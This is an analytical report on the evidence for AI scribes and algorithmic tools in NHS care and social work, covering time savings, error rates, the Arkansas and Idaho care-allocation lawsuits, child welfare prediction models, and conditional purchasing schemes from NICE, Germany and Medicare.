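The effect on burnout looks more consistent than the effect on time. In the UCLA trial, burnout scores improved by about 7% with either scribe, even though DAX saved no measurable time. In the Wisconsin trial, the scribe lowered burnout by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Professional fulfilment, the trial's other main outcome, did not improve significantly.

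Staff knew whether they had a scribe, so hope or gratitude may have influenced their answers. The meta-analysis also found that the range of effects to expect in a new setting includes no improvement in burnout. But the pattern makes sense if a scribe reduces effort more than time. A doctor who no longer types while listening may go home less tired at the same hour. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-site study, says the minutes saved are unlikely to explain the whole fall in burnout.

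AI scribes also introduce a new kind of mistake. Doctors in the UCLA trial said that drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and the researchers recorded one mild safety event. At Wisconsin, automated scoring of 7,966 notes gave an average of 4.4 for accuracy and 4.6 for thoroughness, apparently out of 5. The Wisconsin slides give no matching scores for notes that people wrote unaided, so the averages can't show whether the scribe made records better or worse. Professional coders did compare diagnosis codes, and the scribe's notes matched the final bill better than human ones.

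Neither trial could detect rare harm. The UCLA doctors used a scribe in about 15,000 visits. If one draft in 10,000 led to a serious injury, the researchers would expect one or two cases, too few to compare the injury rate with that of ordinary notes. At the same rate, a service that produced ten million notes a year with a scribe would have about 1,000 serious injuries a year.

### Why NHS figures are larger

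NHS England puts the saving at "up to 2 or 3 minutes" per consultation. Over 25 consultations a day, that would be 50 to 75 minutes, about three or four times the saving measured in the American studies. The comparison is imperfect because clinicians in those studies probably saw fewer patients a day, and "up to" makes the NHS figure a maximum. But a trust might easily use that maximum as an average in a business case.

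The main English evidence is a study that Great Ormond Street Hospital's innovation unit led at nine London sites. It tested a scribe called TORTUS in more than 17,000 encounters, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches supplier registry for AI scribing tech*. Appointments were 8.2% shorter with the scribe, which is 49 seconds of a ten-minute GP appointment. The saving reaches two minutes only when an appointment lasts about 24 minutes. NHS England doesn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at two or three minutes, but the figure fits a hospital clinic much better than general practice.

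Clinicians in the London study's emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift. Rotenstein and colleagues found an increase in visits of only 1.7%. Part of the difference may be real, because an emergency doctor who finishes early can see the next person in the waiting room, whereas an outpatient clinic has a fixed list of appointments. But NHS England doesn't mention random assignment in its accounts of the study, and the number of patients a doctor sees also depends on how ill they are and how many beds are free.

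The London study estimated from its results that giving scribes to more than 11,000 emergency clinicians could create room for over 9,000 extra consultations a day. This assumes that clinicians who have never volunteered for a pilot would use the scribe as often and as well as those who did. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that doctors in an American emergency department used a scribe in 11% of eligible encounters, and that a tenth of the users accounted for 70% of its use.

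Local pilots have reported still bigger savings. St George's Hospital in London reported saving 47 minutes per emergency shift, enough to see one more patient. In Leicester, a hospital trust is giving scribes to thousands of clinicians after a pilot found a saving of eight minutes per consultation (Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Scribes Enter NHS Wards at Scale*). The UCLA doctors spent about four and a half minutes on the entire note before they had a scribe, so they could not have saved eight. Leicester may have longer consultations, or its pilot may have counted letters as well as notes. Another trust would need to know which before using the figure.

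Whether an AI tool saves time can also depend on what it is compared with. In one of the emergency studies in the same review, doctors spent 4.3 minutes on the notes of adult patients with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. If a hospital replaced its human scribes with AI, its doctors might spend more time on notes, though it would pay less in wages.

### Memory and logs

Some studies measure time savings by surveying clinicians, and others use data from the records system. The main outcome of *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* was how long clinicians remembered spending on their notes before and after they got the scribe, and the large number of notes doesn't make those memories more accurate.

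People usually overestimate savings of this kind. A doctor remembers the long consultation that the scribe summarised perfectly and forgets the dozen short ones in which it saved nothing. Correcting a draft feels easier than writing from scratch, so it may also seem quicker. Enthusiasts are more likely to answer the survey. Few people can accurately recall how long they spent on notes three months ago.

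Logs avoid these problems but have others. They only measure activity in the records system, so they miss the time a doctor spends correcting a draft in the scribe's own app before copying it across, which makes the scribe look faster than it is. They can also miss savings, for example when a doctor used to write on paper or dictate letters. Logs usually average across all visits, including those without the scribe, while a doctor asked about the tool will describe the visits when it was on.

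AI scribes can reduce documentation time without shortening appointments. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut the time primary care clinicians spent on documentation by 69% in encounters with simulated patients, but the total length of the encounters did not change significantly. The clinicians spent some of the saved time reviewing and editing the drafts. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians in real clinics may also spend saved time on patient messages and test results, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*.

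A trust that wants a reliable figure can use both system logs and clinicians' own reports. Logs, with a comparison group, measure the minutes saved. Clinicians' reports are better evidence of how tired or distracted they feel.

### From minutes to value

Suppose an AI scribe saves a doctor three minutes of typing per consultation, but checking the draft takes one minute. The net saving is two minutes per consultation, or 50 minutes over 25 consultations a day. If the doctor uses half of that time productively, the hospital gains 25 useful minutes a day, and the rest is lost in short gaps between patients.

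If the doctor's time costs £60 an hour, or £1 a minute, and the doctor works 200 clinic days a year, the useful time is worth £5,000 a year. If the licence costs £100 a month and training takes four hours, the first-year cost is £1,440. The table applies the same invented costs to the savings researchers logged. Those savings already allow for any editing in the records system, so the table deducts nothing more for checking.

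| Source of the saving | Net minutes saved a day | Useful minutes a day | Value a year | First-year result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 50 | 25 | £5,000 | £3,560 gain |
| Afshar and Baumann | 20 | 10 | £2,000 | £560 gain |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 16 | 8 | £1,600 | £160 gain |
| UCLA trial, Nabla, over 25 notes | 10 | 5 | £1,000 | £440 loss |

At these prices, the scribe pays for itself if it saves about 35 seconds per consultation, after subtracting the time spent checking its notes. That is well below NHS England's figure of two or three minutes, so a trust can doubt that figure and still have good reason to buy. It has less reason to buy licences for staff who will rarely use them. In the five-site American study, only 32% of clinicians with a scribe were known to use it for at least half their visits, and those clinicians saved 27 minutes a day on notes.

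The calculation leaves out the trust's own safety work and any upgrade to its computers. The NHS Confederation, which represents health organisations, has pointed out that some of them lack reliable wifi. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of less exhausted staff, which may be worth more than the time saved.

The estimate depends most on the assumption that half the time saved is used well. Two spare minutes after each patient aren't enough for another appointment. To see more people, a clinic has to combine those minutes, for instance by adding one slot to the end of each list, and staff may reasonably object if managers presented the scribe as a way to get home on time. A trust can't count the same 25 minutes as both an extra appointment and rest.

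Doctors may also skip the minute of checking each draft. If they do, the net saving rises from 50 minutes to 75, and a dashboard that measures only time will show them as the most productive users. The signed note is the main safeguard against the errors that UCLA's doctors reported, so a trust under pressure to meet a target should audit a sample of notes alongside the time logs.

An AI scribe can save cash when it replaces something the hospital pays for. The University of Wisconsin's health system cut the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35, and its costs fell by $4.4m. An NHS trust that pays an agency to type letters might save money in the same way, but a trust whose doctors type their own notes will not. In the United States, more appointments can also bring in income, though Rotenstein and colleagues put this at only $167 a month per clinician.

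Health Innovation Network's *What is a minute saved by AVT worth to the NHS?* (2 December 2026) concludes that saved time has value when it leads to something else, such as a fuller consultation, a better record, time to learn or extra capacity. It does not set a single price on a saved minute. The network based the paper on a roundtable with NHS providers, NHS England and suppliers. It recommends that services agree before launch which of these benefits matter most. It also recommends that clinicians lead the introduction of scribes as a change to how a service works, with note templates that suit the job and attention to delays elsewhere in the patient's care.

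Deciding in advance gives the trust something to measure, but this list is so broad that almost any result can count as success. If appointments don't get shorter, the trust could say that consultations were fuller, and if staff see no more patients, it could say that they may feel better. Before introducing the scribe, a trust could guard against this by choosing one or two outcomes, measuring them, and writing down how large a change would justify renewing the licences.

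### The case for moving fast

Supporters of a quick rollout argue that delay also harms people, because patients wait longer and exhausted staff make mistakes or leave. If a scribe really gave each of 1,000 clinicians 25 useful minutes a day, a trust that spent a year on further study would lose about 83,000 hours of care. Digital Health reports that senior NHS digital leaders want an end to repeated AI pilots. Their view has some merit, because trusts would learn very little from another small pilot without a control group. The King's Fund's *Our response to the government's announcement of investment in NHS technology* also welcomed the £10bn plan as a possible "turbo charge" for better care.

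The argument is strongest for scribes, because a doctor can correct a draft before signing it, a trust can cancel licences if the results are poor, and two randomised trials point to less burnout. It is weaker for app triage, where there is much less evidence and a wrong answer may send a patient away from the doctor they need before any clinician has looked at the case.

Trusts can, however, adopt a tool quickly and still measure its effects. The UCLA trial took two months and the Wisconsin trial took 24 weeks. A trust equipping thousands of clinicians can't train them all on the same day, so randomising the order of training need not delay the rollout.

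## AI in social work and the allocation of care

Social workers write long records of visits and assessments, so councils have bought AI scribes too. Some welfare agencies also use software that affects people more directly, by calculating how much help a disabled person gets or flagging families for a child protection visit. In Arkansas and Idaho, the main faults in such software became known only after people who had lost care went to court.

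### Why proof is harder to get

Most of these tools need no regulator's approval before sale. Software that sets hours of help with washing and dressing, for example, is not a medical device. In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that health staff have medical device rules and guidance on which transcription tools to use, while social workers may be using products that neither covers.

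The outcomes are also harder to measure. A hospital can count deaths within 30 days, but adult social care aims at independence, choice, dignity, control and quality of life, according to NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital care technologies*. Questionnaires can measure some of these, but people differ in how much they value each one. A fall sensor may make one person feel safe and another feel watched. Many people who use care become frailer whatever anyone does, so a good tool may only slow their decline. A council can't detect this without a comparison group.

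Existing records are poor evidence of what people needed, because they mainly show what an agency did. For example, a child's removal from home goes on file, but there may be no record of harm to a child in a family that nobody visited.

Few councils could run a large trial alone. Detecting a fall in yearly care home admissions from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 people in each group, as with the ward alert, which is more than a small council supports. Buyers often rely on supplier demonstrations, recommendations from colleagues and word of mouth, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Developing evidence standards for digital technologies in adult social care* (2026). The department adds that suppliers produce much of the evidence.

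Mistakes can also have legal force. A nurse can ignore a false alarm, but someone whose official care budget is too low has to live within it or appeal. A social worker's notes may become evidence in court, and BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports a warning that staff could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors that AI introduced into those notes.

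### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for carers to visit people whose disabilities are severe enough to qualify them for a nursing home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person got. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that sorts people into groups by their diagnoses and their answers to an assessment. Most recipients were then limited to fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

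The argument for the algorithm was that it was objective. The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains that the federal Medicaid agency approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. An objective tool was appealing because two nurses might give the same person different hours. An algorithm can give the same hours to everyone with the same answers, but those hours may still be too few.

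Seven recipients sued in January 2017, alleging that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43% (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*). A judge stopped the department from reducing the plaintiffs' hours, and the state Supreme Court upheld his order that November. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule. The Associated Press (2018) put the number of people affected at about 8,000.

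Griffen ruled that the department had not given people clear enough notice that it was changing how it assessed them. He did not decide whether the new hours were adequate. Faults in the software emerged separately. Colin Lecher (2018), in The Verge's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, reports that the supplier had installed a version that ignored problems with diabetes. A coding error for cerebral palsy also gave hundreds of people wrong results, mostly too few hours. The state could probably have caught both errors before launch by running the software on a few past cases for each common diagnosis and asking nurses to check the results.

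The state could not go back to relying on nurses' judgement, because a federal official told it that her agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department instead passed an emergency rule to keep using the algorithm. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two, the newspaper reported. The plaintiffs had won on procedural grounds, and the department was able to use the same algorithm again under a new procedure.

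Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) describes a later suit over the programme, in which three disabled people said that the department had improperly cut or ended their help at home. The department agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures.

### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's case went further into the quality of the evidence. The state pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community, and a formula sets the most it will spend on each person in a year. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how it worked. An assessor recorded the person's needs, and a spreadsheet added or subtracted a fixed sum for each answer:

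budget = starting amount + sum of the adjustments for each answer

The software started one plaintiff at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, which brought her to $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments. This formula is much simpler than modern AI, but the people it affected could not see how it worked. The state at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represented the plaintiffs.

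Once the formula was disclosed, the data behind it looked weak. The department had started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as clearly wrong. Many of the others had identity numbers that matched nobody, or impossible values such as a $24m budget for one person. The software used 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. The department argued that this was still a statistically adequate sample. Judge B. Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too. The department's own analyst had also found one region substantially underrepresented, a problem that an adequate sample size does not correct.

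The department's staff estimated that the formula gave between 10% and 15% of people too little. The department defended the formula by showing that the average person spent less than their budget. Winmill did not accept the average as conclusive, and he was right, because an average can hide large cuts for some people. Suppose 100 people each get 20 hours of care a week, and a new formula gives 80 of them 22 hours and the other 20 only 12. The average is still 20 hours, but a fifth of the people have lost eight hours a week.

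The department had not counted how many people received budgets that were too small. It knew it should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so, and a manager testified that lawyers had advised against any testing during the lawsuit. Staff had been able to reconsider budgets until the department abolished that step, and they had raised 62% of those they reviewed. People with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to ask for a review, so the formula may have been right more often than that figure suggests. The rate was still high enough that it should have prompted an investigation.

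Appeals were not a reliable safeguard either. Officials who rejected a first appeal gave no reasons. Nearly 39% of the people in the programme had no legal guardian, and the department did not pay anyone specifically to help them appeal. It also kept the assessor's scoring booklet out of hearings, partly because the publisher feared losing sales if people copied it. Winmill ruled in March 2016 that the formula's unreliability "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and so violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. He ordered the state to plan improvements and regular tests, though he did not demand perfection.

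The parties settled that year, but Idaho still had no fair replacement in November 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state missed a final deadline in June 2022. The plaintiffs accuse it of stalling, while the department blames unforeseen problems, according to a later order of the US District Court for the District of Idaho. A document in the Idaho Legislature's records (2026) adds that the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns shortly before the launch.

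Secrecy contributed to the delay. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), the state wanted to set budgets with another assessment tool while keeping the tool's manual from the people assessed, and the court held in 2023 that this would be unconstitutional. An agency that buys a tool for allocating care should therefore get the right to disclose how it works, or it may pay for something it can't lawfully use.

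Both states could have run their formulas in silent mode first. An agency can calculate new hours for a few hundred people while they keep their existing care, then have experienced assessors visit those facing the largest cuts. This would uncover coding errors and people whose needs don't fit the categories, though it would not settle how much care is enough, which is partly a political question.

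### Predicting which families need help

*Three roads to Rome* (2021) describes how governments have also bought tools that predict which families will run into trouble, hoping to cut costs and target services better. In London, Hackney council piloted a system from the company Xantura that combined records from several public services and alerted social workers to families who might need early help. The council dropped it in 2019, saying that it had not delivered the expected benefits and that data quality had been a problem. This explanation leaves open whether the predictions were wrong or staff already knew the families it flagged.

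What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre in England, then tested the idea publicly. Its researchers worked with four councils to predict eight outcomes, according to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021). They took cases at the point where a social worker was deciding whether to intervene and estimated whether each would escalate later.

Before building the models, the researchers set a pass mark of 0.65 for average precision, which summarises precision (also called positive predictive value) across all possible thresholds. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the same as the share of children whose cases escalate.

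No model reached the pass mark. Knowledge Hub's *What Works for Children's Social Care (WWCSC) report* (2020) summarises this as a failure to predict accurately whether risks would escalate. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of the children they flagged were not at risk. In a group of 1,000 children of whom 100 were at risk, a model with these error rates would flag 50 children, only 20 of them at risk. It would not flag the other 80 children at risk, and a busy team might take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

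A supplier could fairly object that these were the researchers' own models, built on data from only four councils. Michael Sanders, who led the centre and co-wrote the study, told Community Care in *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* that anyone who says the method works should now "transparently publish how effective their models are". Buyers could reasonably make such publication a condition of purchase.

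More data may not make predictions about families accurate. An American project gave research teams almost 13,000 pieces of information, collected from birth, on each child in about 4,000 families and asked them to predict six life outcomes. According to *Bad decisions*, a campaign page by Rights for Children, no team predicted the outcomes well, and complicated methods did no better than simple ones. Much of what happens to a family may depend on events that no database can record in advance, such as a new partner or a lost job.

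### The contested case of Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone phones to report suspected child abuse or neglect, the tool searches county records and gives a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the estimated chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Staff use the score when they decide whether to investigate.

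Allegheny County prepared more openly than Hackney, Arkansas or Idaho. It published the developers' methods, commissioned an ethical review and paid for an independent evaluation. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office*, by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University (2019), compared decisions before and after the tool's launch. Staff became somewhat better at identifying children who needed further help, and the gap between the rates at which the county opened cases for Black and white children narrowed. Staff did not become more consistent with one another.

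The critics' main evidence is about racial disparities. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) covers four years of decisions. If staff had followed the algorithm alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The actual gap, with staff making the decisions, was 9 points.

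The two results are compatible because the Stanford team compared staff who had the tool with staff who had not yet received it, while Cheng's team compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone. Together they suggest that the score may help people who can overrule it, and that the county would take a serious risk if it based decisions on the score alone.

Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues (2023) object to the design itself in *The Devil is in the Details*. The model used records from jails and public mental health services, and the mental health records leave out parents who can pay for private treatment. Parents also can't erase an old record by doing better. Because the model predicts removal, it may predict which families the authorities tend to separate rather than which children are in danger, much as the American health algorithm predicted cost instead of need.

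The developers have a partial answer. In a 2020 study of hospital records, they found that children with high scores were also more likely to need treatment for injuries, an outcome that social workers don't decide. So the score does carry some information about harm. Allegheny seems to have bought its tool more carefully than most agencies, but its effect on children's safety, the outcome that matters most, is still unclear. The county never randomly withheld the score from some staff to test whether showing it makes children safer.

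### Note-taking tools and the time they save

Social workers like note-taking tools, which make no predictions, much better than predictive tools. The best known in Britain is Beam's Magic Notes, which records and transcribes a conversation, then drafts a summary in a format that the council has agreed. Eighty-five councils were using it in early 2025. By December, according to techUK (2025), more than 100 were using it, with 50,000 staff.

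Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov of the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research, evaluated the tool with 91 staff in Swindon, Barnet and Camden between April and September 2024. Beam commissioned the evaluation. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that staff rated the tool 4.26 out of 5. The researchers interviewed 11 of the staff in depth, and several said they wrote up assessments much faster and could pay more attention to the person in front of them. A social worker with ADHD, dyslexia and arthritis said the tool at least halved the time an assessment took.

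Councils have also published their own savings figures. The table adds figures from Kingston, which appear in a collection by the children's charity Coram (2025), and from Dumfries and Galloway, whose service director spoke at the CELCIS webinar.

| Council | Reported saving | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Swindon | Assessment conversation cut from 90 minutes to 35, and follow-up notes from 4 hours to 1.5 | Community Care |
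| Ealing | 44% to 50% of time spent on administration | Community Care |
| Kent | 7 hours a week | techUK |
| Kingston | At least 4 hours a week | Coram |
| Dumfries and Galloway | Up to 9 hours a week | CELCIS |

These figures are hard to compare because they use different units. They are also much larger than the 15 to 20 minutes a day that American studies found for doctors. Seven hours a week, for example, is 84 minutes a day over a five-day week. Part of the difference is probably real, because a social worker's assessment takes far longer to write than a clinic note. But keen early users and other changes at the time may also have inflated the figures.

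The fall in Swindon's conversation times from 90 minutes to 35 needs more explanation. A note-taking tool can shorten a conversation by removing pauses for writing. The director from Dumfries and Galloway said that such pauses took up 30% to 40% of some complex meetings. If pauses took up 40% of Swindon's 90 minutes, removing them would still leave 54. The rest of the reduction may have come from simpler cases in the trial, or from people having less time to talk. One reader of Community Care asked how a shorter assessment conversation could be a benefit, and a council can't answer that question by timing conversations.

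Dumfries and Galloway has a better plan than most for measuring how the tool affects staff time. Before buying it, the council studied how its children and families staff spent their hours, and it intends to repeat the study after a year of full use. It also told staff that the purchase was not meant to save money, so any time saved should go to families. Of the 1,100 people it trained, about 300 used the tool regularly, and an average for those 300 would not apply to the rest.

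### False entries and the people who check them

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, published in February 2026, is based on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, and covers 17 councils in England and Scotland. Nearly all the social workers said the tools helped them. Some had halved their paperwork and were working normal hours for the first time in years, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. One used the extra time to message children about their day at school.

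They had also found false entries in the drafts. In one case the AI had written that a person showed signs of suicidal thoughts, though nobody had mentioned any in the conversation. The social worker noticed the error and removed it. Other drafts had the wrong names, or dwelt on pets and the weather when what mattered was that a child's parents were fighting. Bruff told the webinar that one social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific".

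Everyone agreed that the social worker must check the draft, but they differed widely on what checking involved. Some spent two minutes looking for obvious mistakes before pasting the text into the council's system. Others spent an hour, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that works on care law, and some checked so thoroughly that they saved no time. No one admitted to letting errors through, but several had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records.

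Interviews can show that such errors happen but not how often. The councils could have measured the error rate, but most measured hours saved, assessments completed and waiting lists. Some added staff wellbeing or the quality of records, and a few with more resources consulted people with experience of care. Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that money worries push councils towards light pilots and sometimes reduced procurement checks, and that buyers have no detailed comparison of tools for accuracy or bias. Parker also accepts that a carefully used tool may produce better notes than an overstretched social worker would, but testing this would require checking notes written without AI for errors too.

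Beam responds to concerns about accuracy by saying that its transcripts are 98% accurate, that it designs and tests summary formats with each council, and that staff must check every draft. It also argues that people who aren't busy writing notice more and ask better questions, which fits what social workers told both research teams. The 98% figure is less reassuring. At that rate, an hour of conversation, perhaps 9,000 words, would contain about 180 errors, and one of them could be a missing "not". The figure also covers only the transcript, and a language model can add an invented symptom when it turns an accurate transcript into a summary.

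Lepone (2025), in *AI-based gender bias could thwart care delivery, research finds*, reports that researchers at the London School of Economics tested AI summaries of the care records of 617 people. They changed only the person's gender and compared the results. Google's Gemma model tended to play down women's needs, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A social worker reading a single summary would have no reason to suspect bias, but a council could ask a supplier to run the same test on its current model, which would cost little.

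Dignity is harder to test than gender bias, but researchers have begun to test it. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) studied public views of AI note-taking in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, and Jed Meers described a related experiment at the webinar. His team randomly gave carers in England one of three descriptions of a needs assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary that the social worker checked. The third also used an AI tool but didn't mention checking. Ratings were much lower for the third description. With checking, the tool scored better than handwritten notes on transparency but worse on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case. The carers were reacting to an imagined meeting, but a council could ask people the same questions after real ones.

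Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports on discussions with 137 people about Magic Notes. Among participants from the general public, 83% felt positive about the tool, compared with 75% of those receiving social care. Some participants asked why the consultation came only after more than 100 councils had piloted it.

### How one council bought Magic Notes

Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, published on the government's register of algorithms and dated December 2025, gives an unusually full account of the council's purchase. It describes a pilot followed by a 12-month contract, negotiated with Beam, for up to 6,000 hours of recorded conversations in adult social care. The council approved a data protection assessment in October 2025, trains every user, and lets anyone refuse to be recorded without losing care.

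The council's entry on Magic Notes describes security in detail but gives little evidence, and it includes no results from the pilot. Under alternatives considered, the council names no other product and writes only that it chose Magic Notes for its fit with local needs and its "integration capabilities". Yet the entry also states that Beam does not connect the tool to other council systems, and staff copy each summary across by hand. The council cites Beam's accuracy figure of 98%. It acknowledges that strong accents or unusual speech could lead to unfair outcomes, but gives no separate accuracy figure for people who speak that way.

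Newcastle reviews the project every month and plans a formal evaluation at the end. Beam deletes its data, including recordings, within 120 days, so an evaluator who starts in the twelfth month could compare notes with recordings from only about the last four months. The council would do better to check a random sample of notes against their recordings throughout the year. If one note in 50 contained a serious false entry, checking 150 notes would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

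These gaps don't mean that Newcastle chose badly, since the contract is short and the tool is popular elsewhere. Other councils can learn from the purchase only because Newcastle published an entry. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the government to require every council to publish one for these tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. The entries would be much more useful if they included the pilot's results and the improvement that would justify renewing the contract.

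### NICE's planned framework

In May 2026 the government announced that it had commissioned NICE to adapt its evidence standards framework, which was designed for health care, to digital technology in adult social care. The Department of Health and Social Care's main reasons were that evaluators measure outcomes inconsistently, too much evidence comes from suppliers, and the sector has no shared way of judging quality or value. NICE expects to publish the new framework in spring 2027.

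NICE says the framework may cover products such as care planning systems, fall sensors, digital medication systems and tools that support staff. The last category could well include Magic Notes. The framework will set out what evidence a product needs on safety, effectiveness and value, and will take account of consent, dignity and whether people have digital access. NICE expects it to draw on research, practice and personal experience. That is reasonable for an outcome such as dignity, which only the person concerned can report, but it would be a mistake to accept testimonials about time savings in place of measurements.

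NICE will not assess or approve individual products, so a council will still have to compare a supplier's evidence with the standards itself or find someone who can. The framework should at least help small councils ask for the same information, so that a supplier can prepare one good answer instead of a different one for each council. It will not cover children's services, where prediction tools have done worst, and NICE's examples don't include software that decides how many hours of care a person gets.

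## Buying on condition that evidence follows

In a conditional purchase, a public buyer pays for a tool for a limited time while someone collects the missing evidence, then decides whether to keep it. Newcastle's 12-month contract for Magic Notes, with an evaluation at the end, is close to this. But a purchase is only conditional if some result would make the buyer stop, and Newcastle's published entry doesn't give one.

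Suppose an NHS trust wants software that marks possible fractures on X-rays in its emergency departments. Before the software goes live, the trust and the supplier agree on the claim to be tested, such as that doctors will miss 4% of fractures instead of 5%. They also agree on a comparison group, perhaps departments that get the software six months later. They decide who will record each missed fracture, from which system and for how long. They choose someone to judge the results, preferably neither the supplier nor the consultant who championed the software. The contract sets out what happens if the software falls short of the claim, such as a lower price, narrower use or removal.

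Small studies often end without a clear answer. If doctors miss 50 of 1,000 fractures without the software and 40 of 1,000 with it, chance could easily explain the difference. A contract that ends only if the software is shown not to work will probably continue after such a result. The buyer and supplier should therefore agree in advance whether an unclear result ends the purchase or extends the study once.

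### NICE's early-use assessments

NICE gives conditional verdicts through early-use assessment, formerly called early value assessment. Under *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a committee considers whether a product has "plausible potential" to meet an unmet need and offer value for money. The committee can allow the NHS to use the product while evidence accumulates, restrict it to research, or recommend against it.

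The first verdict usually comes with an evidence generation plan, which lists the most important gaps, the outcomes to measure, studies already under way and possible sources of real-world data. The permission lasts for a fixed period, after which NICE reassesses the product for routine use.

Most of NICE's software evaluations now take this form. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* reports 33 evaluations covering 236 digital products, and 28 of the 33 used the early-use process.

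The committee can reach different decisions on products that do the same job. pharmaphorum's *AIs can be used for fracture detection, says NICE* reports that NICE allowed urgent care services to use four AI products for two years and limited a fifth to research. Two of the four, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert, are for patients of any age, while BoneView and RBfracture are for those aged two and over. All four still needed regulatory approval and a satisfactory DTAC assessment.

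NICE had been stricter in September 2023 about software that checks chest X-rays requested by GPs for lung cancer. It restricted all such software to research, but let hospitals already using it continue if they evaluated it and a clinician also reviewed the images. The government had announced its fund for AI in chest imaging that June. NICE's caution looks better justified now that the LungIMPACT trial has found that moving suspicious X-rays up the queue did not speed up diagnosis.

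An early-use recommendation comes with no funding. Trusts don't have to buy the product, and those that do must pay for data collection themselves. A trust that buys one of the fracture products should copy the relevant parts of NICE's plan into its contract and set the contract to end with the plan's two-year period. Otherwise, the trust could still owe three years of fees if NICE withdraws its recommendation.

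Suppliers now have more reason to collect good data during the conditional period, because they can hope for guaranteed funding afterwards. NICE's technology appraisals, which carry a funding mandate, now cover selected devices and digital products as well as medicines. Sarah Byron, who directs NICE's work on health technology strategy, explains in *How NICE is opening pathways to digital HealthTech for the NHS* that the change applies from April 2026 and that devices no longer have to save money to win a recommendation.

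Byron also describes late-stage assessments, which compare products that are already widely used. These could help a trust replace a poor product with a better one, but they come after the trust has spent its money.

### Germany's provisional listings

Germany's scheme for digital health applications covers some apps while evidence of their benefit is still being gathered. Since 2020, doctors have been able to prescribe apps from a directory run by the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices, and statutory insurers, which cover about nine in ten people, have to pay for them. A company with a comparative study that shows better health or better-organised care can apply for a permanent place in the directory. A company with only early data and a study plan from an independent institution can apply for a provisional place lasting 12 months, which the institute may extend by up to another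 12.

If the company can't show a benefit by the deadline, the app is removed from the directory and insurers stop paying for new prescriptions. By the end of 2024, nearly 70 apps had entered the directory, most of them provisionally. More than half of all those apps held permanent places by then, and roughly ten had left.

The company sets the price for the first year, and insurers then negotiate a new one with it, with arbitration if the two sides can't agree. The price of somnio, an insomnia app, fell from €464 to about €225, and the price of zanadio, an obesity app, fell from about €500 to €218. The lower price applies from the thirteenth month even if the negotiations finish later, so a company may have to repay a large sum. Zanadio's maker filed for insolvency in 2023. Under more recent rules, at least 20% of the negotiated price must depend on measured success.

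Insurers object, with reason, to paying a price the company chose for an app that may not work. But the deadline has led companies to run many randomised trials that might otherwise never have happened. Apps are also easier to remove than hospital software. A typical prescription lasts 90 days, so when an app leaves the directory its existing users finish within months, and no hospital has to rebuild its systems.

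### Paying for outcomes in the United States

In December 2025, Medicare announced ACCESS, a ten-year experiment set to start in July 2026. The scheme pays organisations that use technology to manage long-term conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. They receive a recurring fee for each patient, but they get the full amount only if enough patients meet health targets, such as a set fall in blood pressure.

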